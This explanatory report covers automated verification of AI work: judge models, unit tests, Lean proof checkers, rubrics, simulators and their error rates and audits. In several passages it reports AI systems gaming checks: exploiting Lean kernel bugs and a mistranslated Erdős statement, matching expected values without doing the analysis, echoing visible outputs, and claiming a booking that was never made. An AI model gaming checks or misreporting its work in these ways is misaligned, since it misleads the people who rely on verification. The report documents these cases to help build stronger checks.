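# Automating the verification of AI work with judge models, unit tests, simulators and rubrics, and the human review it still needs

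## What verification is and which kinds of check exist

Verification is deciding whether a piece of work meets its requirements. Engineers used the word long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *verification*, uses the definition from the quality standard ISO 9000: confirmation, by objective evidence, that an item fulfils its specified requirements. According to Electropedia (2024), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, the evidence can come from inspecting the item, doing a calculation a second way or reading documents.

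With AI systems, the item is an output, such as a program, a translation, a legal memo or a reply to a customer. A verifier is any person, program or other model that decides whether the output is acceptable, and its decision is a verdict. People are slow and expensive verifiers, so organisations that produce a lot of AI output hand much of the checking to software. They then have to find out how often the software is wrong and how much checking people still need to do.

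The software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification (are we building the product right?) from validation (are we building the right product?). A verifier can only check work against the requirements it has, so a report can meet every requirement in its brief and still be useless if the brief asked for the wrong thing.

### Three uses of a verdict

A company may combine verdicts to estimate what share of its assistant's answers were acceptable last month, or whether a new model does better than the old one. Only the total matters in these estimates, so a good answer that the verifier wrongly fails can offset a bad one that it wrongly passes.

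Other verdicts decide whether a single output goes to the customer or is sent back. Errors don't offset each other in this case, since a customer who receives a faulty report gains nothing from the verifier wrongly holding back a sound one elsewhere. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which a model produces many candidate answers, a scoring model roughly grades each one, and a resource-intensive verifier decides which to accept.

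The third use is as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, a verifier marks each one 1 or 0, and the training procedure makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, the name comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. Training is the most demanding of the three uses because the model's output shifts towards whatever the verifier accepts. In one experiment from the survey, Egashira and colleagues planted a fault in a checker so that a wrong answer could receive the reward if it included the word "python". The model trained with this checker finished with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% when it trained with a sound checker.

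The same verifier is often used for several of these purposes. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same set of checks (exact matching, a maths checker, a judge model and code execution) to compute rewards during training and to measure correctness afterwards. If a fault in a check inflates the reward, it also inflates the test score, and it cannot be detected from the scores alone. As a precaution for the judge model, the paper uses two further judges from different model families to regrade part of the output.

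### The kinds of check

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. Lean is a widely used one. Gupta and Joshi note that Lean checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks that it behaves as specified. A test of an addition function might supply 1 and 2 and expect 3. Unit tests take almost no effort to repeat, but they cover only the cases their writers thought of.

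A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model applies to grade an output. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, describes one for software patches in which each criterion gets a pass or a fail and the weighted results add up to a score between 0 and 1.

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares the output of another model. It can assess free text, which fixed rules mostly cannot, but its scores are less repeatable than a program's. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave their judge three identical copies of one output, and it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

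A simulator is software that stands in for users, tools or the physical world during a test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes customer-support tests in which a second model plays the customer. A program then checks the records, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

A person with enough time and the right expertise can check nearly anything. A qualified person's verdict on an output is called a human label, and human labels are the reference for measuring every automated check. These labels are imperfect, because two qualified people often disagree.

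### From software testing to judge models

Programmers were testing components against written specifications by 1956, when H. D. Benington described the practice for SAGE, the American air-defence system. In *On the reliability of programs*, Edsger Dijkstra illustrated the limits of testing with the multiplication instruction of his university's computer. The machine's 27-bit words allowed 2^54 different multiplications, and trying each one once, at 2^14 per second, would have taken about 30,000 years. He concluded that testing could be used to show "the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". Course slides from the University of Washington (2014) quote a near-identical sentence from his *Notes on Structured Programming* of 1970. Testing spread despite these limits. Kent Beck described a framework for automated unit tests in 1989, and in 1997 he and Erich Gamma wrote JUnit, which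 made such tests routine among Java programmers.

Prose can't be tested by running it, as code can. For years researchers scored machine translations and summaries with formulas such as BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), which count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. These formulas are unreliable for chatbot answers, because two excellent answers to an open question may share few words.

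In June 2023 Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, proposed using a strong model, GPT-4, in place of human raters, an approach they called "LLM-as-a-judge". Others had already tried this, and so had the team in a blog post, but nobody had studied it systematically. The team wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. When both sides named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

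That well-known result excludes ties, and guessing would score 50% on it. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time and two people agreed with each other 63% of the time, while guessing would score 33%. Agreement rose with the gap between the two models being compared, from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so the judge was least reliable on close comparisons, where a judge is most needed. The paper also documented several biases in judge models.

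Recent figures for harder material look similar. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a test of assistants that serve groups of people, the judge model's pass-or-fail results matched the human majority in 88.9% of cases, while individual annotators agreed with each other in 86.3%. *EVIDENT* (2026) had three judge models grade 126 runs of agents that operate graphical interfaces. The judges matched human labels 88% to 92% of the time, but did worse when the evidence lay in icons, images or layout. Some newer judges also use tools, keep a memory and plan their checks before reaching a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of these systems, lists computing demands and delay among their drawbacks.

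### Matching requirements to checks

Few deliverables can be verified with a single check, so it is more practical to split the job into requirements and choose a check for each. Anthropic's standard for a well-posed task is that two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict. A requirement that fails this standard needs rewriting before anyone automates its check.

For each requirement, work through these questions in order and stop at the first that settles the matter.

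1. Can a rule decide it? If the answer follows mechanically from the output (the file exists, the totals match, each step of the proof is valid), use a program or a proof checker.
2. Can it be run? If the output does something, execute it and test the result.
3. Does it need reading? If the requirement concerns meaning, reasoning or presentation, give a judge model a rubric.
4. Does it depend on how users or the world respond? Then use a simulator, and treat the result as provisional until real users or real conditions confirm it.
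5. Does it turn on what people want? Then ask them.

The order runs roughly from cheap and repeatable to expensive and slow. Anthropic's product documentation similarly advises picking the fastest, most reliable and most scalable method that is good enough, with code as the first choice.

Suppose a chain of shops wants to know whether last year's loyalty discount brought customers back. An AI system delivers a chart, a one-page recommendation, and a script that analyses the sales data.

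| Requirement | What settles it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| All three files exist in the formats the client named | A rule | Program |
| The script runs on the raw data without errors | Running it | Execution on a clean machine |
| The cleaning step removes duplicate orders and keeps real repeat purchases | Running it | Unit tests |
| The headline figure in the recommendation matches the data | A rule | Program that recomputes the figure |
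| The chart shows the right values and a reader can follow it | A rule for the values, reading for the rest | Program, then a judge model that sees the image |
| The recommendation follows from the analysis and admits what the data leave open | Reading | Judge model with a rubric |
| The discount would pay for itself in every shop | Customers' response | Simulator of demand, then a trial in a few shops |
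| The advice balances profit against loyalty as the client would | What people want | The client |

The unit test for the cleaning step can use just three rows, with order 101 listed twice and order 102 from the same customer on the same day. The script should return two rows. If it returns one, it is deleting real repeat purchases, which are what the client asked about.

The chart shows why one line in a brief can need two checks. Shi and colleagues found that a judge given only the extracted text of a financial memo, without the charts, still passed the chart items. After they added a model that could process images, the judge caught a bar that showed a gain instead of a loss.

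The most important number in a deliverable needs the most careful check. The same team took 38 office tasks, corrupted that number in each deliverable, and ran the checking programs on the results. None of the programs failed the corrupted deliverable. Twenty-five gave full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but averaged it with the other items, which lowered the total by only 0.4% to 10.7%. The team's remedy is to fail the whole deliverable if this number is wrong, whatever the other items score. The program should also recompute the number from the submitted work. In another of the team's tasks, which asked for a spreadsheet, a report and slides from a messy dataset, an agent could score well by reproducing the expected values without cleaning any data.

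Anthropic advises against most requirements about method, such as that the agent must inspect the data before it writes the script, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee.

### Two kinds of error

A verifier can err in two ways, by passing an unacceptable output (a false acceptance) or by failing an acceptable one (a false rejection). Suppose a company produces 10,000 deliverables a month, of which 60% are acceptable, and its judge model accepts 90% of the acceptable ones and 30% of the unacceptable ones.

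| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Truly unacceptable | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,600 | 3,400 | 10,000 |

A verifier's sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs it accepts, here 90%. Its specificity is the share of unacceptable outputs it rejects, here 70%. Youden's index (J) is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for a verifier no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one, and this judge's J is 0.6.

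The company sees only the bottom row, so it counts 6,600 acceptances and reports a success rate of 66%, but the true rate is 60%. The 1,200 false acceptances outnumber the 600 false rejections by 600, which adds six percentage points. If there had been 600 of each, the reported rate would have been correct even though 1,200 verdicts were wrong.

The judge is less reliable for decisions about single outputs. Of the 6,600 deliverables that go out to customers, 1,200 (about 18%) are bad. Gupta and Joshi show that if the errors are random, J scales the strength of the learning signal in training, so this judge would mostly slow the model's progress. But if the model can learn how to get bad answers past the judge, J is a poor guide to the damage.

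Error rates like these do occur. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge model produced 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections on a set of competition maths problems, while a rule-based checker produced no false acceptances and 10.4% false rejections. A judge model can also err towards strictness. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work in customer-management software, compared its judge with two human raters on 108 decisions. The raters agreed on 96 of them. The judge matched their verdict on 92 of those and falsely rejected the other four.

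False rejections can badly distort a result. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader required "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong. After Anthropic fixed this and other faults in the test, and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%.

A plain agreement rate doesn't show any of this. The invented judge gives the right verdict on 8,200 of 10,000 outputs, and that 82% is in line with the published figures. *One Assistant, Many Memories* reports a real case. Its judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other and ranked the three systems in the same order, but its average score was 0.13 below theirs. A judge like this is good enough for choosing the best system, but not for measuring how good that system is.

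### What calibration means here

To fill in its table, the company in the example needs human labels that show which deliverables are truly acceptable. Calibration means measuring a verifier's errors against human labels and adjusting its scores to correct for those errors. The outputs that have both a human label and an automated verdict form the calibration set. Calibration checks the verifier, which in turn checks the work. Measurement science also separates calibration from verification, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) warns in its *Verification* entry against confusing them.

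Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" to mean the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model is calibrated in this sense if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A judge can be calibrated in this sense but not in the other. Suppose the invented judge attached a confidence of 82% to every acceptance. That would be accurate, since 5,400 of the 6,600 are good, but a count of its acceptances would still give 66%. Calibration also depends on what the confidence is measured against. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* uses the probability that an answer with a given score will pass the verifier, and treats the verifier as correct by definition. If the verifier makes mistakes, a score that predicts its verdicts perfectly will repeat those mistakes.

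Stated confidence is useful for escalation, which means sending a case to a person because the automated check is unsure or the stakes are high. Escalated cases are unusually difficult or important, so their error rate is a poor guide to the rest. To estimate the error rate among the rest, the company needs an audit sample, a set of outputs it picks at random for human review regardless of the automated verdict. It also needs a fresh sample from time to time because of drift, a change in a verifier's error rates or in what it should measure. A new model may make mistakes that the old one never made, and a client may change its mind about what is acceptable.

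## Programs as checkers: proof checkers and unit tests

Programs work well as checkers when the requirements can be stated exactly. Mathematics has the most exact requirements, so proof checkers are the strongest case for automated verification.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks the proofs. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, notes in *The State of Lean* (2026) that people can also export a proof and check it independently.

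With a proof checker, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The result settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The agents ran on a model that the public can't use, so outsiders could not repeat the work, but they didn't need to. Quanta Magazine reported that the formal check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the proof.

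Judge models are far less reliable at checking proofs in ordinary prose than proof checkers are at checking formal ones. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had experts spend more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs by AI models, then gave the same proofs to seven judge models. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

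The traditional objection to Lean is the labour of translating mathematics into it, which Gonzalez and colleagues still list as its main drawback. That labour is decreasing quickly. In September 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that people can now have AI write their Lean code, and that Anthropic's complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem a week earlier had "hardly caused a stir". Some mathematicians now use a Lean proof to claim credit for a theorem before they have written a readable explanation.

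### Checking the formal statement

The kernel can't tell whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose a payments company wants a proof that no payment can take an account below zero, and someone writes this:

```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance payment : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - payment :=
  Nat.zero_le (balance - payment)
```

Lean accepts the proof. But `Nat` is the type of natural numbers, and Lean's subtraction on them never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The theorem therefore holds even for a balance of $5 and a payment of $500, and the company learns nothing about its accounts from it. If the author had used integers (`Int`), the statement would have been false, and the failed proof would have revealed the missing condition.

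Errors like this are common in the problem sets that AI developers use to test theorem provers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman ran checking programs over 13 released versions of five such sets, about 10,000 problems with many repeats, in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). The programs raised 4,833 warnings, 796 of them about subtraction on natural numbers. Most warnings only mark places worth a second look, but 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. One set, ProverBench, accounted for 208 of the 398, mostly because it declared statements as axioms, so a prover could prove a statement just by citing it.

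These faults can raise or lower a prover's score. If the formal statement is false, nobody can prove it. Two provers had solved none of 20 such problems, but after the team corrected them, one prover solved three and the other solved two. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), which reviews another widely used set, notes that a problem becomes easier when the translation drops part of the question, and a prover that solves the easier version still gets full credit.

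Thomas Bloom's website collects open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version of one of them, problem 480, mistakenly had the condition m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. The mathematician Baez reported that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, exploited this error to find a trivial proof. The proof was valid for the miswritten statement but didn't answer Erdős's question.

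Problem 124, which Aristotle proved in November 2025, is harder to classify. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count it as another faulty translation, but Bloom disagreed in Nguyễn's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). He wrote that Erdős had asked a hard version of the question in a 1996 paper and an easy one in two 1997 problem collections, and that Aristotle had correctly proved the easy one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the later version. If so, even a perfect translation of the 1997 text would have missed what Erdős wanted to know, and only someone who knew the history could have noticed.

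The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Scientific American called this allowance an "often-overlooked piece" of the problem. The proof settles the question as the prize's organisers wrote it, but a blowup with no outside force would need a separate proof.

Someone therefore has to read the statement, but usually not the proof, which can be far longer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ask AI models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures. Fifty already had a suitable Lean statement in a public library. The team generated statements for the other 18 automatically, and Bloom reviewed each one for faithfulness to the original problem. When a problem could mean several things, he picked a single question. The study used the same 68 statements for all five models. Further human review is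 needed only for new questions, however many models and answers are tested.

Some teams also automate the reading of statements. *Magenta* (2026), a system that combines mathematical reasoning with Lean, uses a judge model to compare each Lean statement with the original question. The judge's instructions forbid it to solve the problem, because a faithful translation of a wrong answer should still count as faithful. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models as judges of this kind on 92 problems with known faults. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right. They recommend using models to narrow down what needs review and having people make the final decision.

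### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it even though it was invalid. According to the developers' account, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a few lines and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

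The usual defence against dishonest proofs is Comparator, which Adamczewski and Bloom used for their test. It takes a trusted copy of the statement, rebuilds the submitted proof in isolation, and replays it through a fresh kernel. The submission must prove exactly the trusted statement, using the same definitions and only Lean's three standard axioms. This stops a model from redefining a term or assuming the result. It didn't protect against the July bug, because the fault was in the kernel that Comparator relies on. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) recommends also running a second checker, nanoda, which did not have the same bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, so even two checkers are not a complete defence.

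An honest author is very unlikely to hit a bug in a proof checker by accident. The danger is greater when a model trains against the checker, because models can learn to satisfy a check without doing the task. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on a bug in an older version of Lean, where one command reported success without producing a proof that the kernel had checked.

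### How a test suite grades a code change

Most software has no formal statement to prove, so programmers rely on unit tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI coding ability, uses them to grade 500 tasks. Each task comes from a real problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and the report, and edits the code. The grader then runs the project's own tests on the result. Some check the requested fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

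The tests come from the change a human programmer originally made, so they can fail correct code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group runs the benchmark, explains that a model might reorganise code correctly and still fail because it renamed a function that the tests call. Although three programmers had reviewed each task for such problems, Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, and it now labels the whole benchmark "flawed".

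A test suite can fail in two ways. It can be too strict and reject correct work, or it can cover too little and accept incorrect work. The loyalty-discount project from earlier shows both. Its cleaning step has to remove duplicate orders and keep real repeat purchases, and the brief doesn't mention the order of the rows. This test is too strict:

```python
orders = [(101, "Ana"), (101, "Ana"), (102, "Ana")]

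def test_strict():
    assert remove_duplicates(orders) == [(101, "Ana"), (102, "Ana")]
```

A function that returns the newest order first gives the same two rows in reverse order. It meets the brief but fails the test. Sorting the rows before comparing them, with `sorted(remove_duplicates(orders))` on the left-hand side, fixes the test.

The next test covers too little:

```python
def test_weak():
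    assert len(remove_duplicates([(101, "Ana"), (101, "Ana")])) == 1
```

This function passes it:

```python
def remove_duplicates(orders):
    latest = {}
    for number, customer in orders:
        latest[customer] = (number, customer)
    return list(latest.values())
```

The function keeps one order per customer, so it deletes every repeat purchase. The test misses the fault because its data include no repeat purchases.

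### What maintainers think of code that passes

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often code that passes SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for the projects it was written for. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one, although they may sometimes have guessed.

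Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and divided the models' merge rates by it, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Even allowing for this inconsistency, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

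Some rejections concerned style or project standards, which unit tests aren't meant to check and rubrics handle better. Others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, which the tests should ideally have caught. METR also tried a looser standard, passing any patch that a maintainer thought was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. The results were very similar, so the need for minor fixes doesn't fully explain the gap.

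The models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR also found that the gap widened over time, but this result was weak and largely disappeared when the analysis included only the best models available at each point.

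In its main figures, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. In a small, non-random check, the tests had wrongly rejected valid patches on only one of 27 tasks. The benchmark's creators had already screened out many overly strict tests, which may be why most of the remaining errors were false acceptances.

The 68% figure also shows that a single human reviewer's yes-or-no label is a noisy standard for judging a test suite. The same maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so they mostly agreed that the work was good but differed over whether it was ready.

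### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified after finding serious faults in it, and suggested a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026). An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts.

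Two separate reviews followed. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the true figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

The four main kinds of fault were tests that were too strict, tests that covered too little, instructions that left out something the tests required, and instructions that pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. The reviews differed most on low coverage, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. One likely reason is that reviewers can spot an overly strict test by looking at good work that failed it, but to notice a missing test they have to imagine a wrong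 solution that would pass.

The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag got neither review, so it is unknown how many faults the audit missed. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those passes may be good work on tasks with lax tests. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code. These cases can't be told apart from the pass rate alone.

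### How to audit a test suite

The first step is to run the tests on the unmodified code, where they should fail, and on a reference solution, where they should pass. If either result is wrong, the tests or the set-up is faulty.

A pass from the reference solution is weak evidence that a test is correct if the same program also produced the expected answers. Liu, Dai and colleagues, who built and audited tests for 23 software projects, warn in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) that the answers will then match whatever mistakes the reference contains. One of their references applied a delay incorrectly, contradicting a worked example in its own specification, and the team found out only when three models produced identical logs that differed from the reference's. To catch such errors, they work out some expected answers by hand. They also solved each case by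 the method that the instructions prescribed, and found four numerical tolerances that the method couldn't meet, so any model that followed those instructions would have failed.

Next, run the tests on deliberately broken versions of the solution, a technique called mutation testing. Include some correct versions that look different, because a suite that rejects everything would also catch every broken one. For the order-cleaning function, a small set might look like this:

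| Version of the function | Correct? | Strict test | Weak test | Repaired strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one copy of each order | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Does the same, newest order first | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Keeps one order per customer | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Returns only the first row | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Removes a duplicate only if it comes directly after the original | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |

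The last version passes all three tests because the two copies of order 101 are next to each other in the data. Moving the second copy below order 102 fixes the repaired test. The programmer would probably not have thought of making this change without the broken version.

The set should also include lazy solutions that avoid the task. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, built tasks in which a model sees some inputs and outputs of a scientific program and must write a program that behaves the same way. They kept a task only if the reference solution passed and three programs that merely repeated the visible outputs failed. When they dropped the requirement that these three programs fail, such programs could solve 6.8% of the tasks.

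The next step is to collect attempts from several models and read the failures they share. If independent attempts give the same answer and it differs from the reference, the reference may be wrong. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the expected ones because a scale factor was missing from the instructions. Such agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. In another case, four models agreed and the reference was right. The program that generated the answer had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring its area, and the grading path hadn't.

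Finally, a person should read a random sample of the passes. People usually investigate failures because someone complains about them, but a false acceptance looks like success. Liu and colleagues recorded 28 faults in their checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and only two accepted incorrect work, though that imbalance may partly reflect where they looked. One of the two false acceptances was serious. The task was to write a program that simulates fluid flow, but a 134-line program that only evaluated formulas printed in the instructions could get full marks after the team changed the name of one output. The check had relied on the program's own report of its error, which was always zero. The team had to withdraw an earlier claim that passing this task showed a model could write a real solver.

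The sample of passes also gives an estimate of how many are false, which is the starting point for correcting the pass rate statistically.

### How accurate an audited checker can be

Li and colleagues published an unusually thorough mutation audit in October 2026. Their checker isn't a typical unit-test suite, because it compares a program's outputs with reference outputs, but the same method applies to unit tests. They altered correct outputs in many ways, such as changing one deeply buried value, swapping in the answer to a different input, or deforming part of a 3D shape. After they adjusted the checker, it rejected all 28,808 invalid outputs and accepted all 7,065 valid ones.

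A perfect score on the cases used for tuning is not very informative, so they froze the checker and made 1,200 new cases. It got 1,191 right (99.25%). Six of the nine errors were false rejections of 3D shapes that described the same surface with a different mesh. The set had only 24 valid shapes, so the checker wrongly rejected a quarter of them despite its high overall accuracy.

Two people then judged 200 of these cases without seeing the checker's verdicts or the intended answers. They agreed on 96% and settled the rest by adjudication. The checker matched the final human verdict in 98% of cases, with two false acceptances among 100 invalid outputs and two false rejections among 100 valid ones. In four of the 200 cases, the reviewers disagreed with the label the team had assigned in advance, so mutations meant to break an output or leave it valid don't always do so.

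If the company with 10,000 monthly deliverables replaced its judge model with a checker this accurate, the checker would accept 5,880 of the 6,000 good deliverables and 80 of the 4,000 bad ones, for a reported success rate of 59.6% against a true rate of 60%. The judge model accepts 1,200 bad ones. But because the checker's false-acceptance rate is estimated from only two errors in 100, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, which would mean 280 bad deliverables a month. The comparison also assumes that every deliverable has a reference output to check against, and that the mistakes in real work resemble the ones the auditors thought to make.

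## Writing a rubric

Unit tests need an exact requirement, and comparison programs need a reference output. A question like "is this a good recommendation?" has neither, and qualified people often answer it differently. A rubric replaces that question with several narrower ones that different graders should answer the same way.

A small experiment at Google suggests that verdicts can depend more on the rubric than on the person using it. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three members of their team judge 52 patches for five bugs. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 when each rater used their own rubric, and 0.53 to 0.84 for pairs of raters who shared one. When one person graded the patches with two different rubrics, kappa between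 the two sets of verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49.

### Criteria, weights and the total

A criterion is a statement that a grader can mark as true or false of an output, and its weight is the number of points it is worth. Some criteria subtract points for damage. Others are gates, and an output that fails one gets a total score of zero.

Suppose the AI system in the loyalty-discount project recommends keeping the discount in all 40 shops, because repeat purchases rose 12% after it began and it cost only $80,000. The sales data cover 30 of the shops.

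| Criterion | Points available | True of this output? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headline figure matches the sales data | Gate | Yes | – |
| Compares customers who got the discount with customers who didn't | 5 | No | 0 |
| Says whether to keep, change or end the discount | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| States what the discount cost | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Fits on one page | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Extends the result to shops outside the data without saying so | −1 | Yes | −1 |

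The output passes the gate and earns 6 of 12 points, or 50%. If the headline figure had been wrong, the output would have scored zero. To turn the score into a verdict, the company needs a pass mark, which it should check against human labels.

This scoring method comes from *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on 100 office tasks. Its weights of 1, 3 and 5 reflect how much work a person would need to meet the requirement or repair the damage. If the penalties exceed the points earned, the score is zero.

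Gates and penalties can make a rubric very harsh. At least two people also did each of the office tasks without AI, and an expert sent back work that fell short. The best human submissions still averaged 27.79 out of 100, and 29% of them scored zero. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficult tasks and to the penalties for damage. The rubrics may also have been stricter than the expert who accepted the work, so the submissions that scored zero are worth having a person review.

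### Drafts that people review once

An expert can write the whole rubric, but this takes time and must be repeated for each new kind of task. For their main study, Shi, Wei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each of 50 bugs. Given the bug report and the known fix, the model filled in a template with the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of good and bad solutions. One developer edited each draft and another confirmed the edits. A judge model could then apply the rubric to any number of patches for that bug.

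The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, with a median edit of 14% of the draft's length. They deleted material from 39 drafts and added to only three. The most common problem was a requirement that a correct fix didn't need to meet, such as an unnecessary test. Ten drafts followed the known fix so closely that they would have penalised other valid solutions.

The team then compared the judge's verdicts with those of three people on 115 patches that had passed the test for their bug. The judge's kappa with the people was 0.75 on the 81 patches where all three agreed, and 0.57 on all 115 after the three had settled their differences. With the unreviewed draft rubrics it was only 0.38, about the same as when the judge had the known fix and no rubric (0.39).

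Human review of the rubrics greatly reduced false rejections but not false acceptances. The published rates imply that the judge rejected 15 of the 44 valid patches and accepted 19 of the 71 invalid ones when it used the unreviewed drafts. With the reviewed rubrics, it rejected 3 valid patches and accepted 22 invalid ones. This is plausible, since the reviewers mostly deleted requirements. If the judge at the company with 10,000 monthly deliverables had these error rates, reviewing the rubrics would cut the good deliverables it rejects each month from about 2,050 to 410, but raise the bad ones it accepts from about 1,070 to 1,240.

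Fourteen of the 22 false acceptances were on patches that the human raters had disagreed about, so some of these errors reflect hard cases. The team has not yet measured how much time the method saves, which will depend on how many outputs share each rubric.

### Rubrics from an agent that explores the code

Scale AI had an agent write the rubrics without human review. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a bug report and up to 30 turns to search the project's code. The model then wrote about 20 criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. The criteria covered where a patch makes changes, whether it does what the report asks, whether it avoids cheating (such as weakening a test), and whether it should run correctly. GPT-5 then read each patch and scored it from 0 to 1 against the rubric, without running any code.

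To test these scores, the team had a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, write 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified, then used the scores to pick the best one. A pick succeeded if it passed the project's tests. Random picks succeeded 22.6% of the time, and perfect picks would have succeeded 51.4%. Two competing methods also began with an agent that explored the code. In one, the agent wrote tests to run on the patches. In the other, it wrote its own fix, and a judge model scored each patch on its similarity to that fix.

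| Method | Best-of-16 success | Preparation per task | Grading per patch | Total per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 40.6% | $0.245 | $0.003 | $0.293 |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | $0.499 | $0.001 | $0.515 |
| Patch similarity | 36.6% | $0.640 | $0.006 | $0.736 |

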